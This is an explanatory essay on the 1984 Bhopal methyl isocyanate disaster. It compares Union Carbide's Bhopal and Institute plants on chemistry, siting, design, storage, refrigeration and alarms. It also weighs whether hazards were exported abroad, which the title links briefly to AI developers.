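# Union Carbide's safety standards at Institute, West Virginia and at Bhopal, and whether AI developers could move risky work abroad

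## Methyl isocyanate and the two Union Carbide plants

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a volatile, very toxic liquid that chemical companies use to make carbamate insecticides such as carbaryl (sold as Sevin) and aldicarb (sold as Temik). In the early 1980s two plants made MIC with technology from the American company Union Carbide Corporation (Union Carbide). Union Carbide owned the plant at Institute, West Virginia. Its subsidiary Union Carbide India Limited (Union Carbide India), in which it held 50.9% of the shares, ran the other in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. On the night of 2–3 December 1984 a storage tank at Bhopal overheated and vented a cloud of gas over the city, killing thousands of people.

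The disaster led to new chemical safety law in the United States. It also raised a worry, as the US National Research Council noted in *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), that the chemical industry was exporting risk to developing countries along with its technology. Comparing Bhopal and Institute is an unusually good way to test that worry, because the company and the chemical were the same. The companies that train the most capable AI models now raise a similar question, because they could in principle do their riskiest work in another country.

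### The chemical

A molecule of methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) attached to a nitrogen, a carbon and an oxygen in a row. The double bonds in that row make it highly reactive, which is why pesticide makers use it. MIC boils at 39°C, just above body temperature, because its molecules are light and don't form hydrogen bonds with each other. Those bonds, which keep water liquid up to 100°C, would require a hydrogen on the nitrogen or oxygen, and MIC has none there. At 20°C its vapour pressure is 54 kilopascals, more than half of atmospheric pressure, so a spill on a mild day evaporates quickly. The gas is about twice as dense as air and stays near the ground.

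Very little of it does harm. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, cite a workplace limit of 0.02 parts per million, against 50 for carbon monoxide. (Rohatgi directed a government research laboratory in Bhopal at the time and helped to assess how to dispose of the MIC left in a second tank.)

Plants that keep MIC in bulk are supposed to keep it cold, between −10°C and 0°C according to the National Research Council. The cold reduces the vapour the liquid gives off and slows two heat-releasing reactions that MIC takes part in.

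One is MIC's reaction with water, which produces methylamine and carbon dioxide. When there is much more MIC than water, most of the product ends up as trimethylbiuret, a heavier compound that is relatively harmless. The main danger is the heat from the reaction. By Ayres and Rohatgi's figures, each kilogram of water that reacts releases about 8.6 megajoules, enough to bring about 20 kilograms of ice-cold water to a boil.

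MIC also reacts with itself. Three molecules can close into a ring, called the trimer, or many can link into a long chain. Forming the trimer releases about 1.3 megajoules per kilogram of MIC and requires no other reactant, only a trigger such as iron salts or chloride ions. Ayres and Rohatgi report that the trimer can form up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Before Bhopal, commercial MIC had seemed hard to set off, and there was no known case of it starting to react with itself. Chemists generally attributed this stability to traces of phosgene in the product, but they could not explain the effect.

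Together the two reactions can cause a runaway, in which a reaction's heat speeds it up faster than cooling can slow it. A little water reacts with the MIC and warms it. The warmer MIC begins to react with itself, which warms it further, and after that the heating no longer depends on the water.

### From phosgene to pesticide

MIC is made from methylamine and phosgene, a poison gas. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, describes the process at the Indian plant. Workers made carbon monoxide on site and combined it with chlorine to get phosgene, which reacted with methylamine to form methylcarbamoyl chloride. Heat then split this intermediate into MIC and hydrogen chloride. A distillation column separated the MIC from the chloroform solvent, and the refined liquid went into storage tanks. From there it went to another unit, where it reacted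 with naphthol to form carbaryl.

A manufacturer can also make carbaryl from the same three ingredients without making any MIC, by reacting phosgene with naphthol first and then reacting the product with methylamine. Union Carbide made carbaryl this way at Institute until 1978. According to the National Research Council, the company said it switched for higher yields, less waste and less corrosion. Ayres and Rohatgi write that the industry preferred the MIC route because the older one would have meant storing gaseous phosgene. Since the MIC route also starts from phosgene, the practical difference is which of the two poisons a plant keeps in stock. In *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), an entry in a government file of industrial accidents, the French Ministry for Sustainable Development says that the older route has a less toxic intermediate but costs more, and that nobody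 should have stored an intermediate like MIC in such quantities.

The history after 1984 gives that view some support. After Institute cut back its shipments of MIC to other American companies, one of those customers, DuPont, developed a process that made MIC and turned it into pesticide almost immediately, so it didn't need to buy or store the chemical. Union Carbide therefore chose to keep large tanks of MIC in both countries for reasons of cost and convenience.

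### Two plants of very different size

Institute lies nine miles west of Charleston on the Kanawha River, in a valley with many chemical plants, next to what is now West Virginia State University. The site was an airfield and then a wartime synthetic rubber factory before Union Carbide bought it in 1947. The company started its first MIC unit there in 1966. All of its output went to other plants and companies until 1976, when Institute began using its own MIC to make aldicarb. A second, larger unit followed in April 1978, the year carbaryl production switched to a process that used MIC. The National Research Council puts the two units' combined capacity at 42 million pounds (about 19,000 tonnes) a year. Union Carbide shut the older unit in 1979 because it expected demand to fall.

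The Bhopal plant opened in 1969 and for its first decade made Sevin from MIC produced elsewhere. By 1978, Institute was shipping MIC in drums to India, France and Brazil. Bhopal's own MIC unit started in 1980, according to the National Research Council and the French Ministry for Sustainable Development. Ayres and Rohatgi date small-scale production there to 1977–78, but 1980 looks better supported.

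At its peak, Bhopal produced about 1,000 tonnes of MIC a year. Ayres and Rohatgi put Union Carbide's American output in 1980 at about 20,000 tonnes. That figure is probably rounded up, since it slightly exceeds the combined capacity of the two Institute units, one of which had already closed. Even so, the American operation was more than ten times the size of the Indian one. Demand fell sharply after 1981, and by late 1984 Bhopal was running at barely half its capacity.

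Yearly output is a poor measure of the danger, however, because a leak can release only the MIC stored at the plant. Bhopal was selling little pesticide, but the tank that failed held 41 tonnes of MIC, about two weeks of the plant's production at its peak rate. A neighbouring tank held roughly 21 tonnes more.

### The night of 2–3 December 1984

The MIC production unit at Bhopal had been idle since October, but tank 610 was still about 70% full. The distillation column had run too hot in its last days of operation, and the tank had received MIC containing 12 to 16% chloroform, where the specification allowed 0.5%. On the evening of 2 December, workers were flushing out pipes with water. At some point water got into the tank, about 500 litres according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development. The pressure inside was 1.1 bar at 10.20 pm and 1.7 bar at 11.00 pm, which the new shift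 took for a normal reading or a faulty gauge. Workers noticed their eyes stinging and went looking for a small leak. Shortly after midnight the pressure gauge went off the scale, the concrete over the tank cracked, and the safety valve opened and stayed open for about two hours. The refrigeration was off, and neither the vent gas scrubber (a tower in which caustic soda solution neutralises escaping gas) nor the flare tower (a stack that burns it) stopped the release.

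A light wind carried the gas along the ground into the shantytowns southeast of the plant, where people were asleep. Many woke choking and half blind and ran out of their homes into the cloud. Autopsies on 300 of the dead showed destroyed airway tissue and lungs swollen with fluid.

How the water got in is still disputed. In the most common account, it came from the pipe washing. Workers had not inserted a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the section being cleaned, and water ran through leaking or open valves to the tank. Union Carbide's experts objected that the tank was more than 120 metres away, behind a series of valves. They argued that someone had connected a water line directly to the tank, by mistake or as sabotage. On either account, the water reached a large stock of MIC that nobody was cooling, so a difference between the two plants' standards for storing and cooling MIC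 could matter whoever let the water in.

The residue in the tank gave investigators more evidence about the chemistry than about who was responsible. About half of the residue was trimer, the product of MIC reacting with itself. Union Carbide's chemists inferred from the residue's composition that between 450 and 900 kilograms of water had entered and that the temperature had passed 200°C. The excess chloroform had broken down into chloride, which had corroded the steel, and the dissolved iron had driven the self-reaction. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a third of the MIC polymerised. Their heat figures imply that most of the heat came from this reaction, which would have released about 17,000 megajoules, against less than 8,000 from 900 kilograms of water.

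The same estimate casts doubt on the usual figure for the release, about 40 tonnes, which is nearly everything in the tank. If a third of the MIC stayed behind as solid, closer to 27 tonnes escaped. Nobody measured the release, and "about 40 tonnes" is best read as the total amount of MIC lost in the accident, including what turned solid in the tank.

### How many people died

Published death tolls for the Bhopal gas leak range from under 2,000 to more than 23,000. Some cover only the first days while others cover decades, and officials and survivors disagree about which later deaths the gas caused.

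Ayres and Rohatgi put the early deaths at no fewer than 1,750 and probably as many as 2,500. The government's Indian Council of Medical Research put the number at 2,500 by 1985, according to Rediff's *Did Bhopal tragedy claim 22,917 lives?* (2011). The state government of Madhya Pradesh has confirmed 3,787 deaths and classes 2,259 of them as immediate. The National Research Council writes that close to 3,800 people died immediately, but it seems to have used the state's total for all deaths. Amnesty International estimates 7,000 to 10,000 early deaths.

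Estimates of the longer-term toll differ more. India's official figure is now 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. The original compensation settlement assumed 3,000 deaths, according to Down To Earth's *Bhopal gas leak*. The state's welfare commissioner, who handled compensation claims, had listed 15,248 deaths up to 1997. In *Curative Petition in the Supreme Court*, the survivors' campaign says the official figure is lower because the commissioner later reclassified 10,044 of those deaths as injuries. That would leave 5,204 deaths, 91 fewer than the official figure. The Week's *Survivors call for correction of figures* (2022) reported that five survivors' organisations put the total above 23,000.

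The official count of 5,295 deaths therefore comes from a claims process and is probably too low. The highest totals depend on how many later deaths are attributed to the gas, which is hard to check now because researchers have lost touch with most of the exposed people whose health they were following. Even by the lowest count, Bhopal was far deadlier than any other accident in the chemical industry.

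### Were the standards different?

Later comparisons of the two plants are hard to reconcile. When the Institute plant had a leak in August 1985, the Los Angeles Times article *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals* described the plant as "virtually identical" to the one in Bhopal. A 2005 review by Broughton, which the National Research Council quotes, concluded that Bhopal ran "well below the safety standards found at its sister plant". The Los Angeles Times article *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reported what Union Carbide's executives said when they presented their investigation in March 1985. They said that the idle refrigeration at Bhopal violated company standards, but that the parent company left most safety matters to its subsidiaries and had not known of the problems.

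All three could be partly right, because they are about different things. Two plants can share a basic design and an operating manual while one runs with its cooling switched off. A parent company can have high standards on paper and nobody on site to enforce them. The comparison has to cover design, equipment condition, staffing and inspection separately, because the plants could differ in one and not in another.

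A lower standard at Bhopal explains the deaths only to the extent that Institute's equipment and practice would have prevented the runaway reaction, contained it, or got people out of the way in time. The comparison must use the standard that Institute's workers actually kept, and the leak there in August 1985 put that standard in some doubt.

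## Why the plant was built in Bhopal and who designed it

Union Carbide kept making MIC at Institute rather than moving production to India. A second MIC unit opened at Institute in April 1978, and it was far larger than the one Union Carbide India began building in Bhopal a few months later.

A weaker form of the charge could still be true. Union Carbide might have chosen India for a new plant because Indian rules would let it build more cheaply and less safely than at home. Whether it did depends on who made each decision between 1966 and 1980, and why.

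### From Bombay to Bhopal

Union Carbide had been in India since 1924, when it opened a battery assembly plant in Calcutta, and its Indian company moved into chemicals in the early 1960s. *Hazard Concerns*, by the economic historian Nasir Tyabji (2012), traces the pesticide project from 1966, when Union Carbide India set up an agricultural products division and applied to the Indian government for a licence to manufacture pesticides. The government issued a letter of intent, a preliminary approval that precedes a licence. The company started a pilot plant near Bombay, then in 1968 decided on its own to move the project to Bhopal.

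*Bhopal Plant Disaster*, a teaching case on engineering ethics (Peterson 2008), lists the likely attractions of Bhopal. The largest cluster of Indian chemical plants at the time was in Chembur, near Bombay, where the air was so bad that residents called the area a "gas chamber". Bhopal had little industry, and both the central and state governments wanted more. The state leased the company a site for 99 years on favourable terms. The site was about two miles from the centre of the old city and had much empty land beside it, though the railway station and some established neighbourhoods were closer than the centre. Weak Indian regulation doesn't explain the choice of Bhopal over Bombay very well, since both cities were under the same national factory law.

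The plant that opened in 1969 only diluted and packaged pesticide. The first letter of intent had lapsed, so Union Carbide India applied again in 1970 and got a second letter in March 1972. The parent company's management approved making MIC and MIC-based pesticides at Bhopal in 1973. In October 1975 the government licensed the plant to make 5,250 tonnes of pesticide a year.

In 1975 the state adopted a new plan for the city that put hazardous industry in a district about 15 miles from the centre. But according to Peterson, state planners classed the plant as "general industry" in 1976, so it could stay and expand on its existing site. Muralidhar (2004), in *Unsettling Truths, Untold Tales*, writes that the zoning rules barred polluting activity within two kilometres of the railway station and that Union Carbide persuaded the authorities to give clearance anyway. Nagaraj and Raman, in *Are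 we prepared for another Bhopal?*, report that some local officials tried and failed to have the plant moved to a safer site.

Here the company clearly did benefit from lax enforcement. But the zoning decision came seven years after the company picked Bhopal. The decision explains why an MIC plant could be built near a railway station and a growing population, but it explains much less about why the plant was in India.

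### What the Indian government wanted

After independence in 1947, Indian governments tried to replace imports with domestic production, partly to save foreign currency. They also put conditions on foreign companies. Peterson lists the main ones: a foreign parent had to share ownership of its subsidiary with Indian investors, train Indians in every part of the business, obtain a state licence for any operation that used foreign technology, and get approval for each foreigner it employed. Pesticides mattered more than most products because drought had caused serious food shortages in the early and mid-1960s, and the government wanted farmers to have the chemicals that new varieties of rice, wheat and cotton needed.

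The lawsuits that survivors and the Indian government brought in New York show most clearly how Indian policy affected the Bhopal project. Judge John Keenan (1986) set out both sides' evidence in *In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster*, when he ruled that the case belonged in India. Under the 1972 letter of intent, Union Carbide India could buy design and consultancy services abroad only if nobody in India could provide them. The government also had to be satisfied with any foreign collaboration and any imported equipment. Ranjit Dutta, who ran the subsidiary's agricultural division from 1973 to 1976, described a policy of "Indianization", in which officials limited foreign materials and foreign consultants' time and required Indian materials and consultants wherever possible.

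Dutta was giving evidence for Union Carbide, which had an interest in playing down its role. But the terms of the letter don't depend on his word, and they fit what Peterson says about Indian policy in general.

The best evidence that the government insisted on local production comes from 1981. After reviewing costs, Union Carbide suggested that its subsidiary import MIC. The government refused because it had approved the project to get local production. It also set January 1985 as the last date for importing naphthol, the other main ingredient of carbaryl. (Peterson says the MIC unit was still under construction then. If the National Research Council's starting date of 1980 is right, Union Carbide was proposing to stop a unit that already worked.) The plant had used imported MIC for years, so importing it would have kept MIC in Bhopal, but the imports came in steel containers, and a leak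 from one of those would have been far smaller than a leak from a 40-tonne stock.

### The memo of 1972 and the proposal of 1973

In its renewed application, Union Carbide India told the government that its parent had made dramatic improvements in MIC technology over the previous three years. But in a 1972 internal memo, which Tyabji quotes, Union Carbide's staff wrote that the first Institute unit had run for a total of 448 days since late 1965 and that "almost every item in this unit has failed and been replaced since start up."

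Tyabji calculates that the unit had run for less than a quarter of the time. Some of the idle days may reflect a lack of orders, because in those years Institute made MIC only for other plants and companies. The equipment failures are harder to excuse. The memo shows that the company knew it was selling a process with a short and troubled record, but it doesn't quite show that the application was false. A unit in which engineers have replaced nearly everything may be much better than the original, and Tyabji says the technology Union Carbide sold to India included the improvements.

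A second set of documents, dated 2 December 1973, came out decades later when survivors sued Union Carbide in New York. It consisted of a short memorandum, a capital budget plan and a 44-page project proposal, prepared for the management committee of Union Carbide Eastern, the parent's regional subsidiary. Citing the proposal, Tyabji writes that the processes for two of the main intermediates were new, and that even the step from MIC to Sevin had undergone only limited trials.

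Campaigners for the survivors read these papers as proof that managers knowingly gambled with lives. In their account, given in Countercurrents' *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Could Have Been Avoided*, the company accepted the danger as a "business risk" and the proposal never mentioned the people living nearby. That omission is damning in a plan to make a poison gas in a city. The phrase "business risk" is weaker evidence, because in a capital proposal it would normally mean the chance that a plant is finished late, costs too much or sells too little.

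The warning about untried processes proved correct for the naphthol unit, which failed soon after its completion in 1978 and again in 1981, after the company had spent $2 million rebuilding it. But naphthol had little to do with the 1984 disaster, which began in a tank of stored MIC. Union Carbide already stored MIC in bulk in West Virginia.

Satinath Sarangi, a campaigner and one of the plaintiffs, also said that Union Carbide built the MIC unit, used untried technology and underfunded the project, all to keep control of its Indian company. The claim about the MIC unit is plausible. India limited foreign shareholdings and preferred foreign partners who had technology that the country lacked, so the unit would have strengthened the parent's case for keeping its 50.9%. The claim about underfunding presumably assumes that a more expensive plant would have meant selling new shares to Indian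 investors, which would have diluted the parent's majority. The company may well have limited spending for that reason, but a tight budget alone doesn't show which safety equipment it left out.

If control was a motive, that is evidence against the idea that weak safety rules attracted the plant. Union Carbide would have been concerned with the rule on foreign ownership instead, and that rule was strict.

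### Who designed what

In November 1973 Union Carbide and its subsidiary signed a design transfer agreement and a technical service agreement. The parent was to supply process design packages, which set out the chemical steps and the general parameters of each unit. The subsidiary was to turn these into a detailed design, including drawings that contractors could use to buy equipment and lay pipes, and then build the plant and start it up.

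Each side in the New York case emphasised the part of the design work that supported its argument. Dutta said that detailed design takes about 80% of the hours in such a project and that Indians did all of it. Between 10 and 15 engineers from Union Carbide India supervised 55 to 60 more at Humphreys and Glasgow, an engineering firm in Bombay. Indian subcontractors supplied the MIC storage tank and its instruments, and the plant's own workshop made the vent gas scrubber. By his account, Union Carbide's process designers visited Bhopal only four times in the five years before the plant started, and no engineer from the parent company approved the detailed drawings.

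The plaintiffs replied that nobody had made substantial changes to the American design while filling in the details. They said that at least nine Union Carbide technicians had gone to India to monitor the work, and that the project manager, John Couvaras, was a Union Carbide engineer who approved the contractors' reports. Dutta said Couvaras was mainly an employee of the Indian company.

Keenan thought that Union Carbide had refuted the plaintiffs with "notable success", but he was deciding where most of the documents and witnesses were, and he expressly made no finding on liability. The share of working hours is a good guide to where documents and witnesses are, but it doesn't reliably show who made the decisions that mattered. Choosing a process and deciding how much MIC to keep in stock take few hours, yet they constrain all the later work.

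There is also evidence that the parent kept an engineering role after supplying the design packages, which Dutta denied. Tyabji writes that Union Carbide's engineering division in West Virginia was responsible for engineering decisions, construction and the operating manuals, and for choosing the project manager and training the first operators. The Independent reported that Charles Becker, a Union Carbide engineer, wrote in a September 1975 memorandum that the parent was involved in procuring safety equipment and control instruments for Bhopal.

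Tyabji describes the Bhopal plant's design as based on Institute's, with modifications for India. The process-safety analysis *Rethinking Bhopal* overstates the similarity when it says the plant was built from Institute's blueprints.

One of those modifications contains the most quoted phrase in the debate. The designers were to fit the minimum instrumentation "suiting Indian conditions", and to use controls driven by compressed air because electronic parts were "not available" in India. Bhopal ended up with largely manual controls, while Institute had computerised alarms. Import policy could explain the missing electronics, because the government wanted to approve each piece of foreign equipment. It explains the "minimum" less easily, because a designer who cannot get electronic sensors can fit more of the simpler kind or store less of the dangerous chemical.

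The gap widened in 1978, when a fully automated unit, more streamlined than the first, opened at Institute. Construction of Bhopal's MIC unit started in the middle of that year, but the company did not add the newer features. Late in 1978, managers discussed redesigning the plant to make it smaller because the Indian market looked weaker than they had hoped, but they decided the project was too far along to change.

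### The dispute over storage

According to Tyabji, Union Carbide India's managers wanted to keep only enough MIC on site to feed the next stage of production. The parent company wanted large tanks like Institute's because it planned to sell MIC to industrial customers in India and elsewhere in Asia, and selling in bulk would require a stock. Tyabji adds that the parent company's engineers preferred large tanks because they could reuse a design they already had.

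The parent prevailed. The plant got three tanks of 57,000 litres each, two for MIC and one to stay empty as a reserve.

Most of what the public knows about this argument comes from Edward Munoz, a former general manager of the subsidiary's agricultural division who later became its managing director. In a sworn statement for the plaintiffs, he said that Union Carbide had decided on bulk storage despite his warnings that MIC was safe only in small amounts. Dutta swore that nobody had ever proposed token storage and that Munoz had had no part in the decision. Union Carbide's witnesses also attacked Munoz's motives. Dutta said that Munoz was a paid consultant to one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, though the company produced no documents to support this, and two of the witnesses said that he was bitter about losing a senior post in 1978.

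Keenan left it to a later trial to decide whom to believe, but the case was settled in 1989 before any court had done so. Munoz's account seems more likely, though it is still one man's recollection against another's. It fits the commercial plan and would explain why the tanks were so much larger than a pesticide plant of that size needed.

Whoever was right about the argument, Union Carbide modelled the MIC storage at Bhopal on Institute's, which does not fit the usual picture of a double standard. By Tyabji's account, Institute went on storing MIC until 2011, under later owners. Countercurrents is wrong to claim that the Bhopal tanks held far more MIC than anyone would have permitted in the United States. The choice of storage did more than any other decision to determine how bad a leak could be, and if Munoz was telling the truth, Union Carbide's Indian managers had asked for something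 safer.

According to Dutta, Indian government officials also inspected the site during construction and approved the layout and storage of the MIC, the refrigeration and the flare tower. The Ministry of Petroleum and Chemicals had asked for information on the chemicals' toxicity as early as 1972 or 1973. These approvals make it difficult to say that the company hid the tanks from the government, but they don't excuse the company, which knew far more about MIC than the officials did.

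### Was Bhopal an export of hazard?

Barry Castleman and Prabir Purkayastha accused Union Carbide of a double standard in *The Bhopal disaster as a case study in double standards* (1985), published in the book *The Export of Hazard*. In *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, Castleman recalls many reports from the 1970s of foreign subsidiaries exposing people to toxic hazards that the companies' home countries no longer tolerated. In 1985, Indian government investigators also hoped to prove that Union Carbide had taken "major design shortcuts" at Bhopal compared with Institute, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. That December, India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research blamed the parent company for faulty design, although the council was a government body and the government was suing Union Carbide at the time.

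Later critics such as Tyabji and Ward Morehouse, who co-wrote *Abuse of Power* (1990), could draw on stronger evidence. Union Carbide owned most of the subsidiary, knew the weaknesses of its process, had better controls at home and, if Munoz is right, overrode a warning from its own manager. The case against the company is that it accepted conditions in Bhopal that it was improving in West Virginia, and that it had the power to insist on better. That case doesn't depend on anyone at headquarters having looked for a country with weak rules.

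Some of the evidence critics use has little bearing on why Union Carbide built the plant. The teaching case *Exportation of Risk*, from the Online Ethics Center, bases its comparison with Institute largely on staff cuts and poor maintenance. Those failings were serious, but they happened after the plant opened.

The opposite reading attributes these decisions mainly to the Indian government. The philosopher Stephen Hicks, in *Lessons from the Bhopal chemical-spill disaster*, argues that the government required local manufacture, gave the detailed design to Indian firms, replaced foreign experts with local staff and chose the plant's site. He links to the journalist Robert Bidinotto, who wrote in 1985 that MIC never needed to be in India except to satisfy the government. Bidinotto later described Union Carbide as the victim of a "bait and switch", in which it came to dilute pesticides and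 ended up, step by step, making poison gas. The best support for this view is the 1981 refusal of the company's request to import MIC, because a company that had come to India to make MIC under lax rules would probably not have asked to import it.

The evidence doesn't support parts of this reading. Hicks says that the government decided to use MIC, but India required local production of the pesticide, not the use of MIC. Union Carbide had made carbaryl without MIC at Institute until 1978. There is also no sign that officials asked for tanks large enough to supply the rest of Asia. Tyabji writes that the company itself decided to move the project to Bhopal, while Keenan left open the question of who chose the site. Union Carbide could also have withdrawn. A critic who replied to Hicks points out that other multinationals left India over the same policies. Hicks says that he knows of no good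 scholarly sources for his account and relied on commentary and journalism.

The dates also count against the theory that strict American rules pushed the plant abroad. Union Carbide India applied for its first licence in 1966 and moved the project to Bhopal in 1968. Congress did not create the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers, until 1970. Union Carbide was under little federal pressure over MIC in the late 1960s, and it later expanded production at Institute.

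India's market and import barriers explain the choice of country better than its safety rules do. Union Carbide wanted to sell pesticide to Indian farmers, the government wanted Indian workers to make it, and a local MIC unit could also lead to sales in the rest of Asia. Weak regulation mattered later, when it let the company enlarge a plant in the middle of a city, and no regulator made it justify the tanks or the minimal instruments. Union Carbide came closest to relocating a plant when the one in Bhopal was losing money. Three days before the leak, it completed a study of dismantling the plant and shipping it to Indonesia or Brazil.

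## Storage, cooling, alarms and gas treatment at the two plants

When Union Carbide presented its investigation on 20 March 1985, Ron Van Mynen, its director of health and safety, named seven of the protections on Bhopal's MIC storage. *Rethinking Bhopal* lists them: refrigeration, a high-temperature alarm, daily sampling of the tanks, pipes for reprocessing or destroying contaminated MIC, an empty spare tank, the vent gas scrubber and the flare tower. By the night of the leak, several of these were off or dismantled, and others were too small to handle it.

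A fair comparison with Bhopal has to use Institute's safeguards as they were in 1984, and the record of those is rather thin. Union Carbide stopped making MIC at Institute after the disaster and installed $5 million of safety equipment before restarting in May 1985, as the Los Angeles Times article *Union Carbide Delays Resuming Production of Chemical That Killed 2,000* reported. The best-known list of Institute's safeguards, in the National Research Council chapter *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience*, describes the plant in about 1992. A later owner spent another $50 million on a modification project that it finished in December 1994.

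### Stock and tanks

Both plants kept their MIC underground. Bhopal had three stainless steel tanks under earth and concrete, numbered 610, 611 and 619. Nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure filled the space above the liquid and kept out air and moisture. Union Carbide's operating manual, which Ayres and Rohatgi summarise, called for this arrangement. It also called for tanks with at least twice the volume of the most MIC a plant would store, or a spare tank kept ready.

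Institute stored much more MIC than Bhopal. Before the 1990s the plant kept it in batches of 240,000 pounds (about 109 tonnes), according to the National Research Council. The figure has no exact date, but it describes the years when Institute still supplied MIC to other companies, so it probably holds for 1984. In the early 1990s the plant's owner defined its worst case as a single tank losing slightly more than that amount. At Bhopal, Tank 610 held 41 tonnes and the whole stock was about 62 tonnes, so by quantity alone Institute was the more dangerous plant.

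In *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014), Macleod, a chemical engineer who visited the abandoned plant in 2013, writes that tank 610 was more than 80% full when its design allowed only 50%. Union Carbide put the figure at about 70%. The 50% limit was also less strict than Macleod suggests, because the manual allowed a spare tank instead, and Bhopal had one.

The spare tank, Tank 619, did not help on the night of the release. It contained less than a tonne of MIC, but its gauge showed it about 20% full, and the operators reportedly left the connecting valve closed for that reason. Opening the valve would have given the hot liquid and vapour more room, which might have delayed the release but would not have stopped the reaction.

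Bhopal had this much MIC in stock because the company was preparing to close the MIC unit. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors, the plan for the last production run in October 1984 was to make MIC until the raw materials ran out or both tanks were full. The plant would then turn the stock into pesticide by the end of the year, after which the company would have had to pay to destroy whatever was left. The plan made commercial sense, but it meant that a plant that was cutting costs had two storage tanks that were, taken together, a little over half full.

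### Cooling

A refrigeration plant cooled the MIC. A pump drew the liquid from the tank and sent it through a heat exchanger, where it gave up heat through a metal wall to a cold fluid, then returned it to the tank. Bhopal's plant had a capacity of 30 tons of refrigeration, a cooling rate of about 105 kilowatts.

The choice of coolant matters because heat exchangers can leak. Union Carbide's manual required a coolant that does not react with MIC, and Bhopal met this requirement by using Freon. Institute departed from the manual by using a water-based brine, until the 1993–94 project replaced it with chloroform. A leaking exchanger at Institute could therefore have let water into the MIC, and the disaster at Bhopal began when water entered the MIC there. Bhopal's design was safer than Institute's in this respect.

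At Institute, cooling water could also leak from a condenser above the MIC still, run down into the storage tanks and start a runaway reaction, according to a safety survey that Union Carbide's managers received on 11 September 1984. *Rethinking Bhopal* reports that, according to the survey, water had contaminated MIC by this route before, with less serious results.

Bhopal lost its advantage in June 1984, when Union Carbide India shut down the refrigeration plant, apparently to save electricity. According to a diagram that Macleod reproduces, the company sent the Freon to other plants, so nobody could have restarted the cooling in an emergency. From June to December the MIC was at roughly 15 to 20°C. Under the manual, it should have been near 0°C and always below 15°C. Institute never let its MIC go above 5°C, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin's summary of Union Carbide's report.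 The company wanted to show that Bhopal had broken its rules, but nothing in the record of 1984 contradicts its claim about Institute.

Working refrigeration could not have removed the heat as fast as the reaction produced it that night. Union Carbide's chemists estimated that the tank contained 450 to 900 kilograms of water, and Ayres and Rohatgi give the heat of reaction as 3,700 BTU per pound of water. By this report's rough calculation from those figures, the reaction with water released 3.7 to 7.3 million BTU. A 30-ton refrigeration plant removes 360,000 BTU an hour, so it would have needed roughly 10 to 20 hours to remove that heat. It would have needed another 45 hours to remove the heat that MIC gave off by reacting with itself, about 17,000 megajoules. The tank went from a normal pressure reading to an open safety valve in about two hours.

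Cold storage would still have made a large difference. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that the self-reaction is up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. If the upper figure is right and the speed rises by the same factor with each degree, the reaction would go about 25 to 70 times faster at 15 to 20°C than at 0°C, and about 8 to 24 times faster than at Institute's limit of 5°C. The reaction with water also slows in the cold. A refrigerator that needs 10 to 20 hours to remove a given amount of heat can keep up if the reaction takes longer than that to release it. MIC stored at 0°C also has to warm by 39 degrees before it boils, compared with about 20 degrees from the temperature in tank 610.

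However, cold does not reduce the total heat that the water can release. Many organic liquids take about 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree. If MIC is similar, the heat from the water could have warmed 41 tonnes of it by about 45 to 95 degrees, so a cold tank could still have boiled if the cooling fell behind and nobody intervened. The main benefit of cold storage was more time for operators to respond. Macleod similarly thinks that refrigeration and reliable temperature gauges might have let the operators prevent the release altogether.

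### Alarms and leak detection

Bhopal's temperature alarm was set to sound at 11°C. With the refrigeration off, the MIC was always warmer than that, so the alarm would have sounded continuously. Workers disconnected it, and nobody reset it to a higher temperature. Workers could still read the temperature on a gauge in the control room, but its scale stopped at 25°C.

The operators at Bhopal had a pressure gauge but no pressure alarm. The pressure rose from 1.1 bar to 1.7 bar in the forty minutes before 11 pm, which was still well within the permitted range of 1.1 to 2.7 bar given in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*. The *Bulletin* says the operator was justified in thinking the pressure normal, and adds that nobody seems to have considered sudden rises as opposed to high readings. Ayres and Rohatgi list an alarm for rapid changes in temperature or pressure among the improvements the designers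 could have made. Such an alarm might have given about an hour's warning before the safety valve opened.

Institute's computerised alarms were more advanced than Bhopal's in 1984. Tyabji describes Bhopal's safety system as manual and "single stage". "Single stage" presumably refers to the controls, since the plant had several successive ways to deal with a leak. Ayres and Rohatgi call the computer "something of a red herring". They point out that dust, humidity and an erratic power supply made electronics less reliable in India, and that simpler devices could have given an early warning.

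Bhopal did not need a computer, but the comparison with Institute still counts against it because its designers did not fit the simpler devices either. Some of its gauges were also unreliable. The one on tank 619 had given a false level, so the operators had some reason to doubt the pressure reading in tank 610.

The Bhopal plant relied on workers to detect leaks by noticing that their eyes stung. Tyabji notes that Union Carbide's own handling procedures ruled this out. On 2 December the method did lead a worker to report a drip at 11.45 pm, but small leaks were common, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break.

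Institute probably had better leak sensors than Bhopal in 1984, though the inventory that lists MIC leak alarms dates from about 1992. The 1993–94 project added sensors that could detect water contamination as low as 2 parts per million. Such a sensor could have warned of the cause of the Bhopal runaway before the temperature rose, but Institute, like Bhopal, seems to have lacked one in 1984.

The Bhopal plant also had a siren to warn the neighbourhood. The control room operator sounded it at 12.50 am, when gas was visibly coming out of the stack. Staff turned the external siren off after about five minutes, as the plant's procedure required. They did not sound it fully again until 2.30 am, around the time the release ended.

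### Scrubber, flare and water spray

If MIC escaped from the tank, it was supposed to go to the vent gas scrubber, an 18-metre tower filled with ceramic packing. Caustic soda solution ran down over the packing and reacted with the gas rising through it. In normal operation, a second pump started automatically if the flow of solution dropped. But the scrubber had been on standby since MIC production stopped on 23 October, and in that state someone had to start the pumps by hand if gas was released.

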